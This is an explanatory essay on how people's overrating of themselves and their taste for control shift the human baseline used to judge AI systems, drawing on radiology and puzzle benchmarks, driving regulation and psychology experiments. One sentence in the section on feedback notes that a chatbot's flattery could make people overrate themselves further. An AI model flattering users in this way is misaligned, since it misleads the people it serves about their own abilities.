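# How self-enhancement bias shapes the human baseline that AI systems are judged against

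## Which human an AI is compared with, and how bias can move that standard

Self-enhancement is the tendency to see oneself more favourably than the evidence warrants. Its best-known form is the better-than-average effect, or illusory superiority, in which most people rate themselves above the average or median person. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s in driving, teaching, leadership and honesty. Separate research examines people's desire for control and what they will give up to keep a decision in their own hands. Both tendencies bear on artificial intelligence (AI) because people mostly judge whether an AI system is good enough by comparing it with a human. Their judgment then depends on which human they pick and how capable they think that human is.

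In November 2025, a research group at Ashoka University in India gave Google's model Gemini 3.0 Pro fifty difficult cases (X-rays, CT and MRI scans) from a test it calls Radiology's Last Exam. The model got 51% right, compared with 45% for radiologists in training and 83% for board-certified radiologists (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). So the model passes if it is compared with trainees and fails badly if it is compared with specialists. Datta and colleagues concluded that such models were not ready for deployment, which amounts to choosing specialists as the standard.

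Models have improved since. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the best models come close to radiologists in raw accuracy on a 200-case successor to the test. The choice of human comparator matters most when a system's performance falls between that of two candidates, and it stops mattering once the system outperforms them all.

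### Five humans to choose from

The human comparator is the real or imagined human whose performance an AI system has to match. A human baseline is that human's measured or estimated score, reported beside the system's. The 45% and the 83% are two baselines for the same test. Five comparators are common.

The easiest human to compare an AI with is oneself. A driver deciding whether to let the car drive has little use for national statistics, because she wants to know whether the car would drive better than she would. That is a sensible question, but she usually has to answer it without any test of her own driving.

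The average person is a rather vague standard, though it sounds more objective, because it leaves open which group is being averaged and whether "average" means the mean or the median. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, shows how much these details can matter. Its makers originally scored players by the number of moves they needed compared with the second-best human on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they later switched to the median human. The switch, together with another scoring change, raised results by only about half a percentage point. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, but this median covers only the players who completed the level.

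Lawmakers tend to prefer a competent and careful person as the standard. New UN regulations require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). In Britain, the section of the Automated Vehicles Act headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024) sets the level at "careful and competent human drivers", or higher. This driver is better than the average one because, as the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains, the average includes people who are drunk or distracted, and skilled drivers who don't always take care. Leaving them out raises the standard without requiring unusual talent, though how far it does so is less clear. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, which is not far short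 of an expert.

Experts are a natural comparison where they would otherwise do the work. If a specialist would otherwise read the scan, the patient is worse off with anything that reads it less well. But if the patient would otherwise get a trainee, or wait three months, the 83% is the score of someone who isn't available.

The last standard is an idealised human who never tires or makes mistakes. The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law on self-driving vehicles in Britain, put forward one version as a possible standard, a human driver "who does not cause a fault accident". Researchers can also create an idealised human by accident through the way they combine scores. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two participants beat each game. In one of the public games, 2 of 14 players did. The human who scores 100% in this sense is a composite, assembled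 afterwards from whoever beat each game. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, raises the same problem with the previous version of the test, where 100% meant that at least two people had solved at least part of each task. Its author knew of nobody who had scored 100% on the tasks used to rank AI systems. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhumans against an exaggerated picture of human ability.

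### Errors about oneself, and preferences about control

Self-enhancement can mean overrating one's own absolute performance (overestimation) or one's rank among other people (overplacement). Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, argue that people often make one error without the other. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better. For example, if everybody gets 3 out of 10 on a hard quiz, someone who guesses 4 for herself and 5 for everyone else has overestimated her score and underrated her rank.

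Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, define the effect as rating one's present abilities, attributes or traits more favourably than those of the average peer, and they find it large and robust. The finding is about groups, and some of the people who rate themselves above average are right, so it does not by itself show overplacement in any one of them.

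Zell and colleagues also distinguish it from the illusion of control, the belief that one can influence random outcomes. That illusion is easy to confuse with the control premium, the expected gain a person gives up to decide for themselves. But a control premium doesn't require an illusion. An investor may know roughly how much better a fund would do than her own picks and still pick her own shares because she likes to.

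Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) illustrate it in *How safe is safe enough?* with a passenger who would happily ride with a taxi driver 50% safer than average but not in an equally safe self-driving car. The passenger isn't driving in either case, so a wish to drive can't explain the difference. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, means giving more weight to advice because it comes from an algorithm.

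### A simple model of the threshold

The acceptance threshold is the lowest AI performance at which a person or institution will use or permit the system. A bit of bookkeeping helps to show what can move it. The inequality below is a device for sorting arguments, not an empirical finding, and nobody need suppose that people calculate this way. Accept the AI if

A ≥ H + m + k

where A is the AI's performance, H is the performance one believes the chosen comparator to have, m is the extra margin one asks of a machine, and k is the price one puts on keeping control. All four are in the same units, say cases solved out of a hundred. (People can be wrong about A as well. Suppose here that they know it, so as to keep the attention on the human side.)

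In principle, one can separate m, the margin for machines, from k, the penalty for losing control, by asking what would happen if a colleague took over the decision instead of a machine. Only k would still apply. In practice the two are hard to separate because, as Shariff and colleagues note, people seem to trust an algorithm less when they feel they have less control over it.

A hypothetical insurance clerk judges 70 of every 100 claims correctly but believes she judges 80 correctly. Her employer offers her a program that judges 76 correctly. She wants a machine to get at least 3 more claims right than she does, and she values keeping the decision herself as much as another 4 correct claims. Her threshold is therefore 80 + 3 + 4 = 87, so she turns the program down and gets six more claims wrong per hundred than it would have.

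The clerk's slight vanity is enough to make her refuse the better program, and so is the combination of her margin and her preference for control. If she saw her own score accurately, her threshold would fall only to 70 + 3 + 4 = 77, still one point above the program's score. If she kept her flattering self-view but had no margin or preference for control, her threshold would be 80, and she would still refuse. A refusal alone is therefore poor evidence of self-enhancement, and an employer who showed the clerk her true score might correct her belief without changing her decision.

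Her self-view changes her decision only for programs that score at least 77 and less than 87. With an accurate self-view, she would accept a program that scores 82. With her inflated one, she refuses it and loses 12 correct decisions per hundred claims, though by her own values she was willing to lose only fewer than 7 to keep control. She would herself recognise this as harm. Refusing the original program loses her 6, which is within her limit, but she doesn't know she is losing any because she thinks she is the better judge by 4 points.

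### Inflating oneself is not the same as inflating humans

So far the clerk has compared the program with herself. Suppose she now joins a panel that will decide whether the program may replace the average clerk in another office, who also gets 70 right. She never made that office's decisions, so k no longer applies. If self-enhancement has raised only her opinion of herself, H is 70 and her threshold is 73, so she approves the program for that office even though she refused it for her own work.

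People can place themselves too high by overrating themselves or by underrating everyone else, and underrating others can lower the threshold further. If she believes the average clerk gets only 62 right, her threshold is 65. Her overplacement would then lead her to accept a program that scores 66, even though it is worse than the people it replaces.

Overplacement raises H when people compare AI with themselves, but when they compare it with the average person, it need not raise H and may lower it. Evidence that people overrate themselves therefore doesn't show that they hold AI to an inflated human standard. Overestimating people in general is a different mistake and needs its own evidence. It can happen, as on the hard quiz above, where the same person credited others with 5 correct answers when they had 3.

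How bias affects the remaining comparators is less clear. Someone who pictures a careful and competent driver may well be picturing herself, in which case her self-regard would indirectly affect the standard. This is plausible but not established.

### Margins that are not mistakes

A high threshold is not in itself a sign of bias. Sometimes H really is high. Shariff and colleagues point out that an extremely safe driver gains no safety from a car only 10% safer than the average driver. There can also be good reasons for both m and k.

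One reason to ask for a margin is that test scores are uncertain. Gemini outscored the radiology trainees 51% to 45%, a difference of three cases out of fifty. When Datta and colleagues ran the model three more times through a different interface and at a higher reasoning setting, it solved between 26 and 30 cases. Anyone using these scores to choose between the model and a trainee could reasonably ask for a wider gap.

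People and models with similar accuracy can also make different kinds of errors. The successor test deducts points for confident wrong answers but not for "I don't know". The Decoder reports that radiologists lead the best model on this scoring by 988.7 points to 758 out of a possible 2,000, even though their raw accuracy is nearly equal. A hospital that asks a machine for more than equal accuracy may simply be allowing for mistakes that nobody will think to check. A fault in a program also appears in every office that runs it, while a clerk's blind spot affects only that clerk's claims.

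Some people reject the comparison with humans altogether. In the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) summary of responses to an earlier call for evidence, several respondents compared self-driving cars with trains and aircraft, which the public holds to stricter standards than drivers. On that view, requiring a safety margin over human drivers does not penalise machines in particular, because passengers already expect as much from any system that carries them.

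As for k, a person may want to choose her own medical treatment even if a program would choose slightly better. A professional who has to answer for a decision has some claim to making it, and people who never make decisions lose practice at making them.

A rough way to tell a reasonable margin from an aversion is to check whether it depends on the reasons given for it. A margin for uncertainty should shrink as test cases accumulate, so one that stays at 3 points from fifty cases to fifty thousand probably had little to do with uncertainty. If the reason is control, the test is whether the person knows what they lose by keeping it. A clerk who knows she is losing 6 claims in a hundred and still keeps the decision has made a choice that others, including the claimants, may dislike, but she isn't mistaken about herself.

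The importance of these terms differs across the three settings where people compare AI with humans. In evaluations, H is a measured score, so a researcher's good opinion of herself has little effect on it, and any distortion must come from the choice of which people to test and under what conditions. Acceptance by individual users is more exposed to bias, because H is often the user's estimate of her own ability. The third setting is rules on override, which occurs when a human replaces or rejects an AI system's output. If the purpose of such a rule is accuracy, it relies on the human doing better than the machine in the cases where the two disagree. If the purpose is to keep a person in charge, lawmakers have set a value of k on everyone's behalf.

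## When rating oneself above average is an error

The best-known evidence that people overrate themselves comes from drivers. In *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 161 people in the United States and Sweden to rank their driving against that of the others in the experiment, in ten bands from the bottom tenth to the top. Of those who ranked their skill, 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the top half. Of those who ranked their safety, 88% and 77% did. Svenson acknowledged in the instructions that the question was difficult, since nobody knew how the other people in the room drove.

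Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023), in *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, repeated Svenson's study online with 1,203 Americans, who compared themselves with the drivers in their state. On a reconstruction of Svenson's scale, 91% put their skill above the median. That scale has no midpoint, so a driver who thinks she is exactly average has to place herself above or below it. When the researchers offered other participants a 50% option, 15% of them chose it and the share above the median fell to 78%. So the scale explains some, but not most, of the original result.

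### What the pooled studies show

Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples from 124 articles, with more than 950,000 participants, and found an average effect of dz = 0.78. The dz statistic is people's average self-rating minus the scale point that stands for the average person, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of how widely they spread). On a seven-point scale where 4 means average, a mean self-rating of 4.78 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a dz of 0.78. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 78% of people would rate themselves above 4.

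By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.5 is medium and one of 0.8 is large. But dz measures how consistently people rate themselves above average, rather than how far above. If everyone in a sample rated themselves between 4.1 and 4.3, dz would be huge even though each person claimed to be only slightly above average. The number of participants is also a little less impressive than it looks, because two studies supply over 800,000 of them. Without the five largest samples, about 45,000 people remain, and the effect is still 0.78.

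Researchers ask the question in four main ways, and the size of the effect depends on which they use:

| Method | What participants do | dz | dz if publication bias is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Say whether they are above or below average | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Direct | Rate themselves against the average person on one scale | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | Rate themselves and the average person on separate scales | 0.70 | 0.47 |
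| Percentile | Say what share of people they equal or beat | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The last column matters because Zell and colleagues included only published work, and journals may have rejected studies that found no effect. One standard check, which adds the studies that seem to be missing, raised the estimate. A second, based on the pattern of p-values, gave an estimate of 0.72. When Zell and colleagues assumed that journals had strongly favoured results in the expected direction, the overall effect fell to 0.50. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to have created the whole effect.

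The effect is weaker for abilities (0.51) than for personality traits (0.89). Under the harshest assumption, the figure for abilities drops to 0.09, but that assumption is a stress test, so 0.09 isn't a best guess. People usually compare AI with humans on abilities such as reading scans or driving, and seldom on traits such as kindness, so 0.51 is a better starting point here than the overall figure of 0.78.

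The effect is also smaller in older samples (Zell and colleagues' model predicts 0.88 at age 20 and 0.44 at 70), and it doesn't differ between men and women.

### Vanity and its rivals

The obvious explanation is that people like to think well of themselves, and Zell and colleagues list a good deal of evidence for it. The effect is larger for traits that people consider important, and in one experiment it grew after participants received bad news about their intelligence. In another, experimenters presented participants' own earlier self-ratings to them as the average person's, and the participants still rated themselves higher than that average.

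The effect is also larger for vague traits, which Zell and colleagues attribute to people defining them in self-serving ways. A cautious driver may think good driving means caution, while a driver with quick reflexes thinks it means quick reflexes. Both can rate themselves above average and be right by their own definitions. A test with an answer key leaves much less room for people to use their own definitions of good performance.

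Other explanations don't require vanity. The main one is egocentric weighting, in which people asked to compare themselves with others think mostly about themselves. Someone who knows that she rides a bicycle well concludes that she is above average, without considering that nearly everyone else rides well too. The wording of the question can encourage this. The effect shrinks when researchers ask how the average person compares with you instead of how you compare with the average person.

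People also rate individuals more kindly than groups. They rate even a randomly chosen stranger above the average person. This could matter for judging AI, because a system is sometimes compared with a particular doctor and sometimes with a statistic about doctors.

None of these accounts explains the whole effect alone. Having people rate themselves and others on separate scales should remove most of the egocentric weighting, but this method still finds an effect of 0.70. Boasting doesn't explain all of it either, since people will bet money on their high opinion of themselves.

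### How most people can reasonably think they are above the median

These explanations all assume that somebody has made a mistake, but perhaps nobody has. The simplest objection is that most people can be better than the mean, a point that *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average* (2013) makes about accidents. If nine people score 50 on a test and one scores 0, the mean is 45 and nine out of ten beat it. Asking about the median, as Svenson in effect did, avoids this problem.

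In *Overconfidence?*, the economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) raised an objection that also applies to the median. Suppose that a third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and that their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Drivers all know these figures but not their own skill, so at the start each can only suppose that she is average. Each then drives for one period and learns whether she has caused an accident.

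A driver who hasn't caused one can update her beliefs with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each skill level by the chance that such a driver would avoid an accident, and then divides by the overall chance of avoiding one. That overall chance is

1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 3/5

so her new beliefs are

P(high skill | no accident) = (1/3 × 1) ÷ 3/5 = 5/9

P(medium skill | no accident) = (1/3 × 3/5) ÷ 3/5 = 1/3

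P(low skill | no accident) = (1/3 × 1/5) ÷ 3/5 = 1/9

She now thinks she is probably in the top third. Three fifths of all drivers are in her position, so three fifths rank themselves above the median without making any error in reasoning.

It may be easier to see with 900 drivers:

| Skill | Drivers | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Medium | 300 | 180 | 120 |
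| Low | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 900 | 540 | 360 |

Of the 540 drivers who think they are probably highly skilled, 240 are wrong, but they have no way of knowing it. The 360 who had an accident give themselves a 2/3 chance of low skill and a 1/3 chance of medium skill. Averaged over all 900 drivers, the probability given to each skill level is 1/3, which matches the actual share of drivers at that level.

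This affects the acceptance threshold. The accident-free drivers put their own risk of an accident at 2/9, or about 22%, which is correct for them as a group, since 120 of the 540 can expect to have one in the next period. Suppose everyone were offered a self-driving car with a 30% risk. It is safer than the average driver, whose risk is 40%, but three fifths of drivers would turn it down. Their refusals would be sensible, because the car would raise their risk from about 22% to 30%. In a survey, though, they would look vain, because most people would rate themselves better than average and reject a car that is also better than average.

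There is a limit to how many people can reasonably rate themselves highly. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, explain it with ten people about to take a maths test. If seven of them each believe they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top three, then on average at least 3.5 people should finish in three places, which is absurd. Six such people would be fine. They might be the six with maths degrees. In general, if a fraction x of people believe with probability at least q that they are in the top y, where y is less than q, their beliefs can all be rational only if

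q × x ≤ y

If people who place themselves in the top half mean only that they are slightly more likely than not to be there, almost everyone can do so without making an error. So even Svenson's 93% doesn't show an error.

Ratings can show an error when people claim to be well above average. Svenson also found that 82.5% of his American participants put themselves in the top 30%, but at most 60% of people can have an even or better chance of being there. In Koppel and colleagues' replication, which used the original scale, about 61% of drivers put themselves in the top 30% for skill, right at the limit, and about 71% did so for safety, which is over it.

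Even this depends on what the drivers meant. In an example from Benoît and colleagues, someone who has never taken an IQ test gives herself a 45% chance of scoring 80, a 45% chance of scoring 110 and a 10% chance of scoring 115. She is probably above the median of 100, but her expected IQ is 97, so she could reasonably call herself above or below average. If Svenson's drivers were reporting their expected skill, their answers are consistent with rational belief. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, conclude that better-than-average data alone cannot establish overconfidence, though they don't argue that people judge themselves well.

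### Bets on an easy quiz

A better test has to measure how sure people are and preferably check whether they turn out to be right. Benoît, Dubra and Moore recruited participants through Carnegie Mellon University for an easy quiz of maths and logic puzzles, and analysed the choices of 129 of them. Before the quiz, participants chose between betting $10 on their own performance and betting it on a draw from a bag of poker chips with known odds. When the draw offered a 50% chance of winning, 74% preferred to bet that they would score in the top half. This is the usual better-than-average effect and, as before, it is compatible with perfect rationality. The shares choosing the more demanding bets were also below the rational limits. Some 52% preferred betting on reaching the top 30% to a 50% draw, where up to 60% could rationally have done so. In their 2009 paper, the researchers therefore reported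 no evidence of overconfidence.

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in a longer paper of the same title, then looked at how the bettors had scored. If their beliefs were sound, at least half of the people who bet on reaching the top 30% should have done so. Only 33% did, and in a rational population the chance of a result that low is under 1%.

In a second experiment, 74 students stated their chance of finishing in the top half, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers. Their answers averaged 67%, though in a rational population they should average 50%, or at most 52% after rounding. The students had already taken a five-question practice quiz. Those with perfect scores gave themselves a 71% chance of finishing in the top half, and 71% of them did. Those who got three or four questions right gave themselves nearly the same chance, but only around 40% of them finished in the top half.

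This is much better evidence of overplacement than any number of surveys, but it has weaknesses. A student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points in the second experiment lost less than 54 cents on average, so she had little financial reason not to overstate them if it made her feel clever. Benoît and colleagues point out that people may also like betting on themselves because it gives them control. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* raises the same concern about such experiments. In the simple threshold model, some of what looks like an inflated H may be k.

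The participants may also have misjudged the quiz rather than themselves. If a quiz is a poor measure of the skill people thought it tested, some confident people will do badly without having been overconfident about the skill. Benoît and colleagues count two other sound experiments that found overplacement and two that didn't, and they consider it an open question how common overplacement is.

Their first experiment offers little support for vanity as the cause. They told some participants that the quiz was an intelligence test and listed the money, health and long life that go with intelligence. This should have made people keener to believe that they would do well, but they bet no differently. (They did score worse.)

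### Why the effect reverses on hard tasks

Benoît and colleagues chose both quizzes because they were easy. On hard tasks, people tend to rank themselves too low. Moore and Healy attribute this reversal to people having an imperfect idea of how they did on a quiz and an even worse idea of how everyone else did.

In Moore and Healy's model, a person's score is the sum of the quiz's easiness, which is the same for everyone, and her own skill or luck. After the quiz, she has a gut feeling about her score, which is right on average but contains some error. She combines that feeling with her prior expectation to estimate her score. She also uses it to estimate other people's scores, because if she did well, the quiz may have been easy. But she may just have been good or lucky, so she adjusts her estimate of others' scores less than her estimate of her own.

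Call her expected score m and her gut feeling y. Let vS, vL and vE be the variances of easiness, of individual skill or luck, and of the error in her feeling. If all three are normally distributed, Bayes' rule gives

estimate of own score = m + (vS + vL) ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (y − m)

estimate of others' scores = m + vS ÷ (vS + vL + vE) × (y − m)

Suppose the variances are 4, 2 and 2, and everyone expects 5 out of 10. The first fraction is then 3/4 and the second 1/2. If the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9, a typical person who is neither vain nor modest estimates 8 for herself and 7 for the others, so she underestimates her score but still thinks she did better than they did. If the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1, she estimates 2 for herself and 3 for the others, so she overestimates her score but thinks she did worse than they did.

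The psychologist Justin Kruger had documented the reversal in 1999, with 37 students at Cornell University, and explained it by egocentric weighting. People know that they juggle badly and forget that everyone else does too. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study online, with 240 people rating the original list of abilities. These are the average percentiles at which participants placed themselves, where 50 is the middle:

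| Ability | Kruger's students | 2022 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Using a mouse | 58.8 | 71.2 |
| Driving | 65.4 | 65.2 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 | 61.0 |
| Saving money | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 | 41.0 |
| Juggling | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Programming | 24.8 | 40.7 |

As in the original study, people's rankings of themselves closely followed their opinion of their own skill and hardly followed their opinion of other people's skill. Korbmacher and colleagues also gave other participants easier and harder versions of each task. People put themselves at the 66th percentile for driving an automatic car in their own country, but at the 41st for driving a manual abroad on the other side of the road, apparently overlooking that other people would find that harder too.

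The role of difficulty itself is less clear. Participants rated saving money as harder than telling jokes but ranked themselves higher at it. And when Korbmacher and colleagues analysed individual ratings together with people's opinion of their own skill, difficulty no longer predicted where people ranked themselves. This is consistent with hard tasks lowering people's rankings by making them feel unskilled, but it means difficulty isn't a separate cause. The overall pattern is still solid. In the seven samples where Zell and colleagues could directly compare easy and hard abilities, dz was 1.10 for easy ones and −0.52 for hard ones.

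### What this predicts for hard tests of AI

Researchers now mostly test AI on tasks that people find hard, such as difficult X-rays or games without instructions. If Moore and Healy are right, a person who tries such a test should overestimate her own score a little and other people's scores by more, and so rank herself below them. Her H would be too high if she compared the AI with herself and further off if she compared it with the average person, so she would be holding AI to a high standard mainly because she overestimated other people.

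None of these experiments involved AI, so this remains a prediction, and it depends on what people expect. In the model, people overestimate scores when a task is harder than they expected, and few people would expect the public to do well on a test called Radiology's Last Exam. They are more likely to overestimate scores on tasks that look easy, such as the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. A reader who learns that humans can solve 100% of the games may not guess how few players beat one of them. Specialists could make the same mistake. A radiologist used to ordinary scans might expect her colleagues to do better than 83% on fifty cases chosen for their difficulty.

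Surveys about self-driving cars often ask people to rate their own driving. Most people feel competent at this everyday skill, so overplacement is the more likely error. But the model implies that even a driver who overrates her rank may underrate how safely she drives in absolute terms. She might then be put off by a car advertised as safer than the average driver, but attracted to the same car if the maker gave its accident rate instead. Real drivers may not behave this way.

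### Culture

Most of this research comes from Western countries. Zell and colleagues classed 222 of their 291 samples as European American, a label they also applied to Britons and Australians, and 36 as East Asian. Across all studies, they found no significant difference between cultures. But in the 11 cases where researchers tested both groups the same way, dz was 0.98 for the European Americans and 0.40 for the East Asians.

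The gap may have more to do with what each culture admires than with modesty in general. The figures were 1.20 and 0.41 for individualistic traits, such as independence, but did not really differ for collectivistic ones, such as loyalty, at 0.96 and 1.03. Only three samples allowed that comparison, and Zell and colleagues excluded everything not in English. Because the comparison covers traits rather than abilities, it is also weak evidence of how people in different countries would judge their own ability against a machine's.

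### What accurate feedback changes

If people overrate themselves because they lack information about their abilities, which they certainly do, telling them the truth should help. Zell and colleagues cite a review of 22 meta-analyses in which people's ratings of their own abilities correlated only 0.29 with measured performance. In *Self-preserving assessments of skill?* (1996), an instructor assessed more than a hundred drivers, whose opinions of their driving were unrelated to their actual skill. Those opinions did reflect the instructor's comments and the drivers' earlier opinions of themselves. So people do respond to what others tell them about their ability, which also means that flattery, including a chatbot's, could lead them to overrate themselves more.

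A chess player's public rating, which rises and falls with their results, is about the best feedback on ability there is. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,388 tournament players who had competed for an average of 18.8 years. The players believed their true ability was 89 points above their rating, which amounts to expecting to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly 2 to 1. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

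Some overconfident players had a reasonable excuse, because an improving player's rating lags behind her ability. But a year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most, and the top players were accurate.

Feedback can still help people judge their own ability. Chess ratings run from a few hundred points to more than 2,800, so a player who misjudges her strength by 89 points still knows roughly where she stands, which most drivers don't. Heck and colleagues had no comparison group of unrated players, so their study can't show how much worse the players would have judged themselves without ratings.

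Information about other people may do less than a person's own record to make self-ratings accurate. In the first quiz experiment, half of the participants saw a chart of earlier participants' scores, and the chart made no difference to their bets. An employer who wants the insurance clerk to judge herself accurately would probably do better to show her own record than the office average. Even then, the evidence from the chess players suggests that she might accept 70 correct claims in a hundred as a fact about last year and still believe she is really a bit better than that.

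## The preference for keeping control of decisions

A clerk who fully accepted her record might still want to decide the claims herself because she likes deciding. This preference, her control premium, is hard to measure because an overconfident clerk with no taste for control would also turn down a better program. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to learn what people believe about their chances before offering them a choice, and then check whether they choose the option that would be best if those beliefs were correct.

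### Betting on oneself or on a partner

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, did this at the University of Delaware. Each participant was going to take a ten-question quiz of logic puzzles and had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz. For 86 of the 108 participants, the experiment went like this:

1. They looked at each question on both quizzes for 15 seconds and stated the chance that they, or their partner, would later answer it correctly. A payment rule rewarded honest answers.
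2. They made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if they answered a certain question on their own quiz correctly, and the other paid $20 if their partner answered a certain question on his. The screen showed the chances they had stated, but not the questions.
3. They took the quiz.

Participants didn't know about the bets when they stated their beliefs, so they couldn't tailor their beliefs to the bets. Someone who cares only about money should take whichever bet she thinks is more likely to pay. If she gives herself a 55% chance and her partner a 60% chance but still bets on herself, she gives up $1 in expected winnings (5% of $20).

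The computer picked the questions at random, so people with accurate beliefs and an interest only in money would have bet on themselves half the time. Based on their stated beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves in 56.3% of choices, but they did so in 59.9%. Mistaken beliefs therefore accounted for roughly two thirds of the excess over 50%, and something else accounted for the other third.

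The overall gap was only 3.6 percentage points because most of the choices weren't close. When the two stated chances were within 10 points of each other, people bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their beliefs implied. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, almost everyone chose the bet they thought more likely to win, so people gave up expected winnings for control mainly when the loss was small.

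Owens and colleagues also estimated how large a disadvantage people would accept to keep betting on themselves. The average was 3 or 6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers treated people who never made a costly choice. That comes to $0.62 or $1.19 per bet, or 8% to 15% of the average bet's value of about $8. For the insurance clerk, the same disadvantage would be 3 to 6 correct claims per hundred, so the 4 in the earlier example is realistic if people value control over insurance claims about as much as control over quiz bets.

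People varied widely around the average. By the stricter estimate, 45 of the 69 people with consistent choices paid nothing for control, 18 paid an average of about $3, and 6 paid to avoid it. People who scored high on a questionnaire about their desire for control did not pay more for it. But they overestimated their quiz scores by more than the others did, so people who say they like to be in charge may mostly be overrating themselves.

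When Owens and colleagues published the study in 2014, they led with a larger gap: beliefs implied betting on oneself 56.4% of the time, and people did so 64.9% of the time. In the 2012 version, the 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22 people, who chose between the bets while looking at the questions and never stated any beliefs. There is a good argument for using this group, because people who have just seen their own estimates may be embarrassed to make a choice that so plainly loses money. But the comparison assumes that the 22 held the same beliefs as everyone else, and the difference between their rate and the other participants' 59.9% could be chance (p = 0.07). If one accepts the comparison, beliefs fail to explain 58% of the extra self-reliance, instead of about a third.

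People might also bet on themselves because they know less about a stranger and dislike unknown odds. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants the partner's own estimate of his chances, his score on a practice quiz and the share of earlier participants who had got the question right. The average person's premium didn't fall, but in the group's pooled choices the gap between beliefs and bets was only 0.4 points. Owens and colleagues attributed this to a few people who repeatedly bet against themselves, and concluded that the control premium is separate from a dislike of unknown odds. That conclusion seems a little too confident, given that the group had only 26 people.

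### Decision rights and delegation

The partner in this experiment had no power over anybody. At work, keeping a decision often means also deciding for other people, and some people may enjoy that. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the value people put on simply having a decision right from its instrumental value, which comes from the better outcomes it can bring. A large majority of their participants valued decision rights beyond this instrumental value. This suggests that the taste for control is more common than Owens and colleagues' stricter estimate implies, although a taste for authority may account for some of the difference.

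*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people paid to keep making their own decisions whether they stood to gain or lose money, even though delegating the decisions that could lose money might have spared them self-blame. According to an early draft quoted in the blog post *The preference for choice* (2016), ignorance did not explain this, because participants had a 50% chance of choosing correctly on every trial, plenty of practice, and complete information about the advisers they could delegate to. They could also say fairly accurately how well they had delegated. So they seem to have known that they were paying for the choice. The experiments were small, with 26 participants in one and 25 in the other, according to *Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein, and Sharot* (2017), an outline of the draft.

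### The illusion of control

The illusion of control, which the psychologist Ellen Langer described in 1975, can look just like a control premium. Owens and colleagues point out that researchers who let people choose who rolls a die can't distinguish the two unless they also ask what those people believe about the odds.

When researchers do ask, they sometimes find the preference without the illusion. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* cites an experiment by Li (2011) in which people preferred a lottery where they picked their own numbers, even though they recognised that this didn't change their chance of winning. Filippin's *Click'n'roll* (2015) reports no evidence of the illusion.

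The illusion of control is also less relevant to AI than its name suggests. A radiologist who reads a scan herself does influence whether the reading is right. If she misjudges anything, it is her own skill, which is ordinary overestimation rather than an illusion of control.

### How a taste for control can pass for overconfidence

Owens and colleagues' method only works if people report their beliefs honestly. They used a payment rule that is common in research on overconfidence. Benoît, Dubra and Moore used the same kind of rule with the students who gave themselves an average 67% chance of finishing in the top half. You state your chance of success, p, and a computer draws a number x between 0 and 1. If x is no higher than p, you win the prize only if you succeed at the task. Otherwise, you win it by chance, with probability x.

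If you only want the prize, your best strategy is to report your chance honestly. If you think your chance is 60% but say 80%, and the computer draws 70%, you are stuck with a 60% bet on yourself when you could have had a 70% lottery. But exaggerating also makes you more likely to end up betting on yourself, so someone who enjoys that has a reason to exaggerate.

In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, the economists Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli work out by how much. Call your true belief b. Let c be the extra pleasure of winning through your own performance, as a fraction of the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 1, then stating p gives you an expected value of

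p × b × (1 + c) + (1 − p²) ÷ 2

where the first part comes from bets on yourself and the second from the lottery. This is highest at

p = b × (1 + c)

so a person who gets no such pleasure states her true belief, and everyone else inflates it.

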